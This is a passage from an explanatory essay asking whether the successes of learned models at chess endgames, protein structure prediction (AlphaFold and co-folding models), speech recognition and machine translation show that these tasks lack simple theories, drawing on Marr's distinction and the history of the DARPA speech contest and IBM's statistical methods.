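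Learned models play chess extremely well, though nobody knows a simple theory of it, and they struggle with Nim, whose theory takes a few lines. If Bouton's rule were unknown, a program trained on five-pile Nim would probably still beat most people, since it plays the opening correctly. Inferring from that success that Nim has no simple theory would be a mistake.

### Looking for a compact description of chess endgames

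In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) gave a language model only the rules of ten games and asked it to choose every weight of small networks to play them, with no training. The Nim network plays perfectly without a table of memorised positions.

In two chess endgames, the compact networks succeeded 84.9% and 100% of the time when a single move decided the outcome, but only 0.57% and 9.13% of the time in full play against an opponent. The only exact networks Garrido Merchán reports for these endgames are complete tables with one entry per position. Checkers looks similar on a larger scale. Its 2007 solution relies on a database of 39 trillion positions, which takes up 237 gigabytes when compressed.

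This is more direct evidence about chess than a match between two programs, but another of the games, Wythoff's game, shows that a failed attempt proves little. Players may take any number of objects from one of two piles, or the same number from both. The network for it needed a table entry for 890 of every 1,000 positions, which makes the game look almost as irregular as the endgames. Yet mathematicians have known its theory for more than a century. The losing positions are 1 and 2, 3 and 5, 4 and 7, 6 and 10, and so on. The smaller number in the nth pair is n times the golden ratio (about 1.618), rounded down, and the larger is that number plus n. The language model's building blocks presumably suited this formula badly. Garrido Merchán notes that a construction gives only an upper limit on the size of network a game needs.

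### Chess and Go on larger boards

Mathematicians have proved that chess and Go are hard to solve, but only for versions in which the board can grow. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on n by n boards, with more pieces on larger boards and no rule that ends long games as draws. They showed that deciding who wins from an arbitrary position takes time that grows exponentially with n, so no method can do it for every position within a time limit such as n^10 or n^100. John Robson proved a similar result in 1983 for Go under a common rule about repeated positions.

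These proofs rule out any quick rule for perfect play in chess or Go on all boards. In Nim, by contrast, the work grows only in proportion to the number of piles and the length of their sizes in binary. But the proofs still allow a good simple theory of ordinary chess or Go.

An ordinary chessboard has 64 squares and a fixed number of positions, so a big enough table could answer every question about it. A theorem about how difficulty grows with the size of the board does not apply to any single size. The theorems also concern the hardest positions. To prove them, mathematicians construct strange arrangements of pieces in which finding the winner is equivalent to carrying out a long calculation. People may never reach anything like these in a real game. The theorems are also about perfect play, but a theory that usually picks a grandmaster's move could be useful even if it were wrong in many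 positions.

A long calculation can also have a short description. Exhaustive search, for example, is extremely slow but can be described in three lines. The same is true of a theorem about Nim, which shows that in any finite game where both players have the same moves and the last to move wins, every position is equivalent to a single Nim pile. This is a simple theory of the whole class, but Zhou and Riis point out that for some of these games, such as Node Kayles, finding the winner is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Working out the size of the pile may therefore take far too long.

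The theorems don't explain KataGo's weakness either. Wang and colleagues expected the program to have weak spots because optimal play in Go is intractable, but amateurs can handle the positions it misjudges.

So the theorems leave open the kind of theory that Marr wanted, one that works for the games people actually play. The best evidence that chess has no such theory is that generations of strong players, who had good reason to publish any general principles they found, searched for them without finding a simple theory. If one existed, it would be more likely to have been found than a simple theory of most other tasks, so its absence is stronger evidence in the Bayesian calculation. The learned programs add less evidence, partly because the grandmasters' experience with AlphaZero's concepts suggests that the search was not finished.

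## Protein structure prediction

Predicting how a protein will fold was Marr's leading candidate for a Type 2 theory. In such a theory, many processes interact, and their interaction is its own simplest description. Marr pictured a long chain that "flaps and flails" in a liquid under many influences. Only a few of the possible interactions matter at each moment, but those few are decisive. If most of the possible interactions are crucial at some stage, any simplification will omit something the outcome depends on.

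In 2020 a huge learned network predicted the folded shapes of proteins far more accurately than any earlier method. It was solving a somewhat different problem from Marr's, so its success where people with equations had failed supports him less than it seems to.

### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. Biochemists call each link in the chain a residue. All residues have the same backbone, but each kind has its own side chain, which may be bulky or small, electrically charged or neutral. Some stretches of the chain coil into a helix. Others run fairly straight, then turn back and lie alongside themselves, forming a hairpin. The whole chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, such as which other molecules it binds.

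According to a hypothesis named after the biochemist Christian Anfinsen, the sequence of amino acids fixes this shape, because the chain settles into the arrangement with the lowest free energy. (Free energy combines the attractions and repulsions between atoms with the number of ways in which the atoms can arrange themselves.) In principle, then, anyone who knows the sequence and the energy function can find the shape:

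shape = the arrangement that minimises energy(arrangement, sequence)

*State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) describes two obstacles to predicting a protein's structure from an energy function. It is hard to write a function that is both accurate and quick to calculate, and even a perfect one would leave too many arrangements of the chain to search. If each residue in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, arrangements.

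Anfinsen's hypothesis can be stated in one line, but like "take the opponent's king" in chess, it gives only a goal. It also has exceptions, since some proteins switch between two shapes and others have long stretches with no fixed shape.

### Simulation, copying and evolution

One way to use the hypothesis is to simulate the physics. Marr thought the most promising work of his day was a brute-force simulation by Levitt and Warshel, who modelled the amino acids, their geometry, the surrounding fluid and random jostling by heat, and ran the model until the chain settled. Later programs such as Rosetta instead sampled many arrangements and scored them with a hand-designed energy function.

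Physics-based methods struggled with even moderate-sized proteins. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) attribute this in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* to the amount of computation needed to simulate molecules, the difficulty of modelling the physics accurately enough, and the dependence of a protein's stability on its surroundings. According to the commentary *Starting at Go*, it was becoming clear by around 2010 that methods based on physics alone would not predict structures to atomic accuracy without a revolutionary advance, and researchers had begun to turn to statistics.

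The easiest statistical method is to copy the known structure of a related protein as a starting point. Related proteins usually have similar shapes, so this can work if about 25–30% of their amino acids match. The protein researcher Carlos Outeiral remarks in his blog post *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that this was hardly prediction at all.

A cleverer method uses evolution. Suppose residue 12 is positively charged and touches residue 80, which is negatively charged. If a mutation makes residue 12 negative, the two will repel each other and the protein may stop working, unless residue 80 becomes positive. Over millions of years, positions 12 and 80 therefore tend to change together. A program that compares many related proteins can detect this pattern and infer that the two residues touch, without calculating any energy.

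Researchers compare their methods at CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose structures are solved or nearly solved but not yet public, and entrants have three weeks to predict the shapes. Before 2018, the best methods combined hand-built scoring formulas with copying and evolutionary statistics. They fell far short of experimental accuracy for most proteins without a close relative of known structure. In 2018, DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which used a network to predict the distances between residues, won the category for proteins unlike any known structure. *Before and after AlphaFold2* gives AlphaFold's total score as 52.8, against 36.6 for the runner-up.

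### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind entered a completely different network, AlphaFold 2, in the 2020 contest. It first searches sequence databases for relatives of the target protein and aligns their sequences in a table with one row per relative and one column per residue. A second table has an entry for every pair of residues. The network's 48 blocks of layers update both tables repeatedly, so that correlated changes in the relatives' sequences can inform the second table, which comes to hold information about how far apart the residues are.

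Those distances have to be possible in three dimensions. If residue A is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 Å apart. The designers therefore arranged the updates in triangles, so that the entry for A and C changes in response to the entries for A and B and for B and C, for every possible B.

The last part of the network turns the tables into a structure. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. At this stage nothing forces neighbouring residues to stay joined. A later step uses a conventional physical energy formula to correct the joints, but this doesn't make the prediction more accurate. The network runs several times, each time taking its previous output as an extra input.

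AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of experimentally determined structures, whereas the weather networks learned from data produced partly with a physical model. DeepMind also used an early version of AlphaFold 2 to predict about 350,000 more structures and added the most confident predictions to the training data.

Half of AlphaFold 2's predictions in 2020 had backbone errors below 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom. The median error of the next best method was 2.8 Å. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that on the hardest targets, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 out of 100, and the second-best predictions scored below 60. John Moult said in his closing remarks to the conference that the problem was solved for single protein chains.

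Both sides of this comparison mixed learning with hand-building. Other groups already used networks to predict distances and a hand-built program to turn those distances into a structure. AlphaFold 2 contains a good deal of human knowledge about geometry and evolution, and Jumper and colleagues describe it as combining the physical and statistical approaches. But it did learn some chemistry without being given a formula, since it forms hydrogen bonds correctly even though nobody supplied a score for them.

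The task has since grown to include co-folding, which means predicting how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. AlphaFold 3 and rivals such as Boltz-2 do this. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, AlphaFold 3 placed small molecules within 2 Å of the right position in 80.5% of cases on a standard test, and in 93.2% when it was given the location of the binding site. A conventional physics-based program given that location does so in about 60% of cases. As of 2026, proteins that switch shape, disordered regions and many complexes of several chains are still hard to predict. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that nobody has a complete explanation of why AlphaFold 2 works so well.

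### The final shape and the route to it

AlphaFold 2 predicts the final structure of a protein chain, but Marr's argument was about how the chain folds, because the interactions he had in mind are decisive at particular moments during folding.

The network does produce something that looks like a route to the final structure. Jumper and colleagues trained extra output layers to convert the tables into a structure after every block, producing 192 intermediate structures over four runs. For one bacterial protein, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the pieces for many blocks before settling on a structure.

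Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) compared the pathways from AlphaFold 2 and other predictors with experimental data on how real proteins fold, and concluded that "current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding", which is also the paper's title. This is not very surprising, because training rewarded accurate structures whether or not the pathways were realistic, and a real protein never starts as the unconnected residues that AlphaFold 2 starts from.

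AlphaFold 2's problem also differs from Marr's because it includes evolutionary records. The model's accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, while going beyond about 100 brings little gain. Marr's chain in a liquid folds because of forces between atoms, and would do so even if no related proteins existed.

This objection also applies to ESMFold, a 2023 model. It needs only the target's own sequence as input, but its weights store information from evolutionary records. It relies on a protein language model, a network trained to fill in missing amino acids in a vast number of sequences. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* found that one such model predicts contacts from short patterns of amino acids that tend to occur together. The model also predicted physically impossible fragments for some isoforms,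 which are variants of a protein made from the same gene.

### Whether the networks learned physics

A network could use evolutionary records and still have learned some physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov propose that AlphaFold 2 has learned an approximate energy function and needs related sequences mainly to find the right region to search. Its later layers would then improve the structure by lowering its energy.

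To test this, they withheld all related sequences and gave the network a candidate structure, called a decoy, along with the target's sequence. They hid most of the side chains so that the decoy would not reveal which sequence it came from. If the network has an energy function, it should be more confident when the decoy is close to the true shape. The test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each, and measured how well each method's ranking of the decoys matched their true quality, with 1 for a perfect match:

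| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, without related sequences | 0.925 |
| DeepAccNet, a network built to judge structures | 0.831 |
| Rosetta's hand-designed energy function | 0.760 |

AlphaFold 2 also ranked decoys better than every method entered in the 2020 contest's decoy-ranking test. But without decoys or related sequences, it predicted the structures of the 133 proteins poorly, with an average similarity to the true structure of 0.408 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the proposal predicts, it could identify accurate structures that it couldn't find itself.

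Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" to mean any function that takes its best values near the true structure and generally tracks how likely a sequence is to take a given shape. They say this need not be free energy in the physical sense. A network that had learned which sequences tend to go with which shapes in the Protein Data Bank might pass the same test.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) found evidence on the other side in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. They took a protein that binds ATP, which carries energy in cells, and changed the 11 residues that hold the ATP in place. In one version they replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, and in another with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket. In a third they replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity. They then ran AlphaFold 3 and three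 similar models.

With glycine, all four models left the ATP in place. With phenylalanine, two kept it entirely inside the pocket and the others shifted it only partly, and some predictions had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues repeated the three changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. After each change, more than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position.

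They also ran physical simulations to check whether each version of the protein would hold ATP. The original held it 61% of the time and the glycine version 42%, so leaving the ATP in place was a reasonable prediction for the glycine version. The other two versions never held it, so they provide much better evidence against the models.

Changes to the bound molecule gave more mixed results. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negative tail with increasingly positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved the molecule partly out of a pocket that should repel it, while the other two models' predictions barely changed. When they blocked a sugar's hydrogen bonds one by one, AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out gradually, but Chai-1 expelled it after the first bond was blocked, when it still stayed bound 81% of the time in the simulation.

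The likely explanation is that a protein with 11 altered residues still has the same relatives. A database search probably returns the same sequences and structures as before, so most of the model's input is unchanged. Masters and colleagues offer this explanation, which makes their results compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's. Roney and Ovchinnikov removed the evolutionary records and found that AlphaFold 2 could assess shapes without them, while Masters's team kept the records and found that newer models, on a different task, relied on them even when the chemistry had changed. A network may contain a fair approximation of an energy function and still give it little weight when related proteins support a familiar answer. Repeating the binding tests without related sequences would help test this.

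### Charge and distance inside the networks

Other researchers have looked for physics inside the networks. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Two Stages of Folding* that earlier work of this kind, including several papers from 2025, mostly examined protein language models. They instead studied the blocks that produce the protein's shape in ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold (an open copy of AlphaFold 2).

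Researchers took the network's internal numbers for a hairpin in one protein, copied them over the numbers for two helices in another, and checked whether the predicted structure then contained a hairpin. Copying the numbers for single residues worked only in the network's early blocks, while copying the numbers for pairs of residues worked mainly in later ones. The early blocks seem to add chemical information, such as charge, to the numbers for pairs, and the later blocks seem to turn that information into distances between residues.

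Lu and colleagues then found the direction in the models' internal numbers that separates positive from negative residues. They shifted the numbers for two neighbouring helices in opposite directions along it, so that the models represented the helices as oppositely charged. All three models then predicted hairpins in some of the proteins. When they gave the two sides of an existing hairpin the same charge in this way, the predicted sides moved about 10 Å apart.

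That is how charges should behave, and the experiment shows that the networks use charge rather than merely encoding it. But a network could have learned to do this from the statistics of natural hairpins, which often have opposite charges on facing sides, without learning anything like a law of attraction. The experiments also covered only short stretches of chain, and some of the altered proteins were physically unrealistic.

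The three models share part of this method. After a simple conversion, numbers from OpenFold produced hairpins in ESMFold in about 15% of attempts, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own numbers. The similarity might reflect something about proteins, but it might also arise because all three models have a pair table with similar updates. Nobody has yet shown whether a model without such a table would learn the same two stages.

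Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, found a less orderly process in OpenFold. They estimated the distances between residues from the pair table after each block, and measured how badly these distances broke the rule that one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together. The violations rose and fell twice. Khire and colleagues suggest that the network alternates between matching the protein to evolutionary information and correcting the geometry. They concede that randomly rearranged errors follow a similar trend, so the network may not be correcting the geometry.

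*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) breaks ESMFold's internal activity into thousands of simpler features, links them in a circuit, and finds that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the links. This is encouraging for efforts to describe the model's solution, but a circuit of named features is still far from a short theory. *bish-bash-fold* sorts features of AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 by what activates them. Some depend on related sequences, some depend on the target's own sequence, and others seem to be priors built into the model. This fits the view that the networks combine several sources of evidence.

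### Marr's guess after AlphaFold

Marr's guess remains mostly untested. By his own argument, the success of a large, complicated system like AlphaFold 2 leaves open whether a simple theory underlies the task. The simulations and scoring formulas it outperformed were also long lists of interactions, so it did not outperform a simple theory. Physical methods failed partly because they were too slow, and a correct theory can be too slow to use, as with factoring large numbers.

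AlphaFold 2 hasn't refuted him either. It has about 93 million weights, and nobody has extracted a short rule from them. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) argues that the weights hold something closer to transferable patterns of folding than a lookup table, since the network also succeeds on proteins with no close structural relatives in the archive. That would make the weights a compressed description, but still one too long for a person to grasp.

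AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a protein's final shape correctly without tracking the interactions that occur as it folds. This weakens one inference from Marr's argument, that if every stage of folding depends on a few decisive interactions, nobody can predict the final shape without following them all. Much of AlphaFold 2's success comes from a principle that can be stated in one line, that residues in contact tend to change together as proteins evolve, although hand-built methods based on this principle never reached AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The final shape of a natural protein is therefore easier to predict than Marr's description of folding suggests, at least when the sequences of related proteins are available.

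The predictors that Outeiral and colleagues tested don't reproduce the route a protein takes as it folds, so there is hardly any success from which to infer whether the route has a simple theory. A short energy function that predicted both the routes and the final shapes of newly designed proteins, which have no evolutionary relatives, would show that Marr was wrong. Continued failure to find such a function would support him only weakly, because finding the lowest-energy shape would take an enormous search even with the right function.

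## Speech recognition and machine translation

In the 1970s DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition contest. Sutton writes that entrants who relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to newer statistical methods. In 1987 a speech group at IBM applied the statistical approach to translation, changing little more than the letters in its main equation. That equation fits on one line, so these two tasks may have a simple theory of a kind.

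### The DARPA contest

The programme began in 1971 and gave its entrants five years. A system had to understand connected speech from cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and less than 10% semantic error. A semantic error means getting the meaning wrong, for example by running the wrong document search. Speakers could use only sentences that an artificial grammar allowed.

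Even under these conditions, the sound alone does not determine what someone said. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) gives the example of a listener who can't tell "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", and so has four possible readings of one short phrase, including "till Bob rings" and "tell Bob brings". The listener has to narrow them down using knowledge of vocabulary, grammar and the subject under discussion. The entrants differed mainly in how they represented and combined that knowledge.

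Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, divided the task among independent programs. One classified sounds, another proposed words, and others parsed phrases or predicted words that the rest had missed. Each program posted its guesses, with ratings, on a shared "blackboard" where the others could build on them. The predictions mattered because the first round of proposals contained only about 75% of the words spoken. In Marr's terms, this design is close to a Type 2 theory.

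HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, worked in much the same way but had a central controller. Its grammar included knowledge about planning trips. It combined the ratings from its different programs by Bayes' theorem, using statistics on how reliable each program had been, so even this knowledge-based entrant was partly statistical.

Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, put nearly everything together in advance. Its builders supplied a grammar of the permitted sentences, a chart of each word's pronunciations, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet (as when "did you" becomes "didja"). A program merged all of this into one network of 15,000 nodes in 13 hours of computing. Each path through the network was one way of saying a permitted sentence. To recognise speech, Harpy looked for the path that best matched the sound, dropping any that fell too far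 behind the best one so far. With this method, called beam search, Harpy typically had to compare only about 3% of the nodes with the sound.

The results at the end of the programme, with a fourth system from the System Development Corporation (SDC), were:

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Words that could come next, on average | Semantic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% |
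| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 or 46, depending on the grammar | 9% or 26% |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% |

HWIM and SDC faced different and apparently harder tasks, so their scores are weak evidence of whose knowledge was better. Hearsay-II's 9% is two sentences out of 22. But Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, consider its results directly comparable with Harpy's and concede that Harpy was faster and more accurate. They give three likely reasons: Harpy could search more of the possibilities, it had better rules for the joins between words, and its makers had tuned it more.

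### Whether statistics beat knowledge

Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system, fits Sutton's description of the statistical side. James Baker built it on hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a chain of states with probabilities attached. *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Baker, 1975) reports that Dragon got 49% of sentences right on five small tasks, the largest with 194 words. According to Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Hearsay-I, a predecessor of Hearsay-II that relied on hand-written modules, got 31% right over a similar range of tasks. In that comparison the statistical system was more accurate than the knowledge-based one, but 5 to 10 times slower.

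Harpy came out of a study of what had made those two systems work. It kept Dragon's idea of a single network but, as Lowerre (1976) explains in *The Harpy speech recognition system*, left out Dragon's transition probabilities, which give how likely each state is to follow another. Harpy did use recordings to learn its templates for individual sounds and, semi-automatically, its charts of pronunciations. People supplied the grammar and the rules for joining words.

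The clear winner of the contest combined hand-compiled knowledge with an efficient search and a little learning. Its success supports what Sutton says about search, but not what he says about built-in knowledge. Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon work, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Sutton's. He saw the project as one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate.

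Frederick Jelinek, who ran the IBM speech group, remembered the contest more as Sutton does. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, calls Dragon clearly the best recogniser and Harpy the next best. The published scores don't support this, since Dragon's are much worse even though they come from much smaller vocabularies. Jelinek was speaking more than thirty years after the contest, and he had hired Baker, whose method resembled IBM's own. His sample sentences from the contest are about warships, whereas Harpy and Hearsay-II answered questions about documents, so he may have been thinking partly of a later DARPA task.

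A third reading groups Harpy with Dragon. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, contrast Hearsay's cooperating modules with systems, including Harpy, that look for the best overall match to the whole sentence at once. This describes Harpy fairly, but it credits the victory to unified search rather than to statistics.

Hidden Markov models later dominated speech recognition for decades, but ETHW's *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model* describes the 1970s version as incomplete and somewhat ineffective, because it could handle only a fixed set of sound labels instead of continuous measurements. Anyone who had applied the inference from success in 1976 would have been wrong about the field's future. A method can lose to another just because it is unfinished, and that applies to short theories as much as to statistical models.

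### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model treats a word as a series of states, each corresponding roughly to one part of the word's sound. At each step the current state produces a snippet of sound, and then the model either stays in that state or moves to the next. The states are called hidden because a recogniser receives only the sound and has to infer them.

Suppose the word "see" has two states, S and EE. S produces a hiss 90% of the time and a hum 10% of the time, while EE produces a hiss 20% of the time and a hum 80%. The model starts in S, and at each step it has a 50% chance of moving to EE, where it remains. A recogniser hears hiss, hiss, hum. If the word ended in EE, there are two ways this could have happened:

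- S, S, EE: 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9) × (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.162
- S, EE, EE: 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.2) × (1 × 0.8) = 0.072

The first is more likely, and together they give a probability of 0.234 that "see" would produce this sound. The recogniser calculates the same probability for other words and compares the results. Because a state can last for any number of steps, the model can handle both slow and fast speech.

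Longer recordings allow far too many paths to list. But what happens next depends only on the current state, so the program only has to store the best path into each state at each moment. Baker could therefore write Dragon's entire recognition process as two equations. The probabilities come from recordings. Training starts from rough guesses, estimates which state produced each snippet, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats.

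### The noisy-channel equation

Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses in information theory, which studies how to recover a message after a bad line has garbled it. They saw speech in the same way. A speaker has a sentence W in mind, the voice and the microphone turn it into a signal A, and the recogniser has to work back to the sentence. The best guess is the sentence that is most probable given the signal. By Bayes' rule,

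P(W | A) = P(W) × P(A | W) ÷ P(A)

and since P(A) is the same for every candidate sentence, the recogniser can ignore it:

best sentence = the W that maximises P(W) × P(A | W)

The first term, the language model, is the probability that someone would say the sentence. The second, the acoustic model, is the probability that the sentence would produce the observed sound, and hidden Markov models calculate it. That probability depends on many things besides the words. The handbook chapter *Speech Recognition* (2013) mentions the position of the microphone, movements of the speaker's head and the telephone line, and reports that machines fell furthest behind people when there was loud noise, echo or multiple sound sources.

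For the first term, IBM began with an artificial grammar, as the DARPA teams had. Jelinek points out that the language model is exactly right there, because the grammar that generates the sentences also fixes their probabilities. Around 1978 the group moved to real sentences from IBM's correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and no longer had an exact model. Stan Petrick, a linguist on the team, told the others, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar." He never produced one, and the phrase became a standing joke.

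They used trigrams instead, which estimate the probability of each word from the two words before it. A trigram model is simple to describe but enormous to write out. For a vocabulary of 100,000 words it has 10^15 possible entries, as Peter Norvig calculates in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Most of these combinations never occur in the training text, and a recogniser that gave them a probability of zero would fail whenever someone used one. IBM's solution was to mix the frequencies of triples, pairs and single words:

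P(third word) = λ₃ × frequency after the last two words + λ₂ × frequency after the last word + λ₁ × overall frequency

Say the three weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If "ripened" never followed "the avocado" in the training text but made up 2% of the words after "avocado", its probability is at least 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 instead of zero.

Jelinek recalls that the group, although it used trigrams, was "sure" a grammatical approach would work better. In 1987 they paid for a large collection of hand-parsed English sentences from which to learn a grammar. They also tried labeling the preceding words as nouns, verbs and so on, and were disappointed when this did not help the model. So at least one team of experts, with money and a strong motive, looked for something more compact than counts and did not find anything that worked better. This is better evidence than the DARPA contest, although it covers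 only the few kinds of grammar that a 1980s computer could combine with speech recognition.

More training data also kept improving accuracy. Between 2003 and 2004, better methods and about ten times as much data cut the word error rate on one test set of recorded conversations from 20.4% to 16.1%.

Neural networks then replaced the older methods one part at a time. Until about 2010, the best systems modelled the sounds of each hidden state with a mixture of bell curves. Huang, Baker and Reddy explain that deep networks replaced the bell curves and greatly reduced errors, but the systems still used Markov states. Researchers had also spent decades refining by hand the measurements that a recogniser receives. They dropped some of this processing and returned to simpler measurements because a network could find better features by itself. Many later recognisers also dropped the Markov states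 and use a single network to turn sound into text.

### From speech to translation

Before IBM's work, translation programs relied on rules. Systran, the best-known of them, dates from the 1960s and used large bilingual dictionaries together with rules for analysing a sentence, choosing words and putting them in order. One rule might move a French adjective in front of its noun, and others would handle the exceptions.

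In 1987 the IBM group began work on the system that became known as Candide. They treated a French sentence F as a garbled version of an English sentence E:

best translation = the E that maximises P(E) × P(F | E)

According to Jelinek, the equation treats the speaker as if they thought in English. The data came from the Canadian parliament, which publishes its debates in English and French. None of the researchers spoke French when they started, though several took an intensive course.

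Here is how the equation would translate "J'ai mangé un avocat". The French *avocat* can mean either "avocado" or "lawyer", and *j'ai mangé* is literally "I have eaten". The probabilities are invented:

| English candidate | P(E) | P(F \| E) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I ate an avocado | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| I have eaten an avocado | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.4 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| I have eaten a lawyer | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.4 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
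| I have an avocado eaten | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.4 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The translation term can't distinguish between the last three candidates, and it ranks all of them above the winner because they follow the French more literally. The English term rules out the candidate with "lawyer", because people rarely write about eating lawyers, and the last candidate, because its words are in the wrong order. *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* (Ney, 2012) describes translation as a set of interdependent decisions about which words to use, where to put them and how to make the sentence well formed. The equation covers these decisions together, without a separate rule for each.

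When the group submitted its first results to a major conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer rejected them, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science". Systems descended from Candide nevertheless became the standard approach. Google's translation service switched from such a system to a neural network in 2016. Neural systems usually estimate P(E | F) directly, predicting each English word from the French sentence and the preceding English words. General-purpose language models, which weren't designed specifically for translation, now also translate well.

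### Whether the equation is a simple theory

The noisy-channel equation has much of what Marr wanted from a Type 1 theory. It specifies what to compute and gives a reason, since choosing the most probable sentence offers the best chance of getting the whole sentence right. It also holds for any algorithm. Baker wrote in 1975 that every speech recogniser has to approximate the most probable sentence, "whether or not the system uses a formal stochastic model". Beam search is one way to look for that sentence, and a network that maps sound directly to text is another.

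The reason does depend on the goal. Suppose a recogniser gives "tell Bob" a probability of 40%, "call Rob" 30% and "call Bill" 30%. "Tell Bob" is the most probable phrase, and on average 0.8 of its two words will be right. But "call Bob" gets 1.0 words right on average, because "call" is the first word with 60% probability and "Bob" is the second with 40%, even though the recogniser gives that phrase zero probability. Researchers usually score recognisers by the share of wrong words, so strictly they need a slightly different equation, which would be just as short.

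A more serious limitation is that the equation can't translate anything by itself. Someone who knows the equation but no French cannot tell that *avocat* has two meanings. Somebody has to supply the two probabilities, which for real language take at least millions of learned numbers. The equation still goes further than "take the opponent's king" does for chess, because it separates two kinds of knowledge and gives the exact way to combine them. So people found a compact part of the theory of these tasks in the 1970s, but nobody has managed to write down the rest compactly.

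In the DARPA tasks, a short grammar defined every permitted sentence, so the language model had a simple and exact theory. For ordinary English, the same equation needs a language model whose contents nobody knows exactly. Whether the right theory of syntax would reduce that model to a reasonable size is a separate dispute.

### What the learned models defeated

Hearsay-II, HWIM and Systran were large collections of rules, so their defeat by learned models is little evidence that speech recognition and translation lack short theories. The later successes of neural networks are even weaker evidence, because the models they replaced were also learned. In speech recognition, deep networks replaced bell curves that a computer had fitted to recordings. In translation, neural networks replaced successors to Candide, which had learned from translated text.

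Jelinek's group beat the rule writers by starting from a one-line account of the problem, the only compact theory in this history. In that respect, the group's translation system, Candide, was more theoretical than the rule-based Systran. Sutton could reply that the account contains no knowledge of language, only of probability. But it is still a short statement of what the task requires, so the success of statistical translation doesn't count against looking for such statements.

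### Vocabulary, idiom and accent

Still, the history of languages provides a good argument that no short theory could be enough to translate well. English speakers say "dog", French speakers say *chien*, and nothing about dogs explains either word. If the pairings in a dictionary are arbitrary, any exact description of them will be about as long as the dictionary.

Picking one English word out of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so a completely arbitrary dictionary matching 50,000 French words to English ones would need around 780,000 bits, or roughly 100 kilobytes. That would take a person a long time to memorise, but it is tiny compared with a modern network. Arbitrary vocabulary therefore rules out a one-page theory of translation, but it doesn't explain why the networks are so large.

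Word choice and idiom may account for more. Norvig argues in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that an adult speaker knows billions of facts about usage, such as that an important football match is "the big game" and never "the large game". At one bit each, a billion such facts would fill 125 megabytes. His count of billions is an impression rather than a measurement, though, and some of these facts follow from more general ones. "Big" can mean important and "large" usually can't, which also covers a big day, a big decision and a big mistake. One fact about a word may explain thousands of facts about phrases, and nobody knows how far this kind of compression would go. It presumably wouldn't work for idioms such as "kick the bucket", which a translator has to learn individually.

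A short rule can be a poor guide to spelling, which a speech recogniser needs to produce text. Norvig tested "I before E except after C" on a trillion words of English. "I before E" alone is right 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because words like "science" and "ancient" outnumber words like "receive". He thinks a model with real insight would have to account for sounds, syllables and the language each word came from. It would be longer than the rule but perhaps much shorter than a list of all the words.

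Accents are a weaker example of irreducible detail, because a region's accent is an accident but often follows regular rules. In much of England, people pronounce an "r" only when a vowel follows it. A theory could not predict that the English would adopt this rule, but the rule replaces a list of separate pronunciations for "car", "hard", "father" and thousands of other words.

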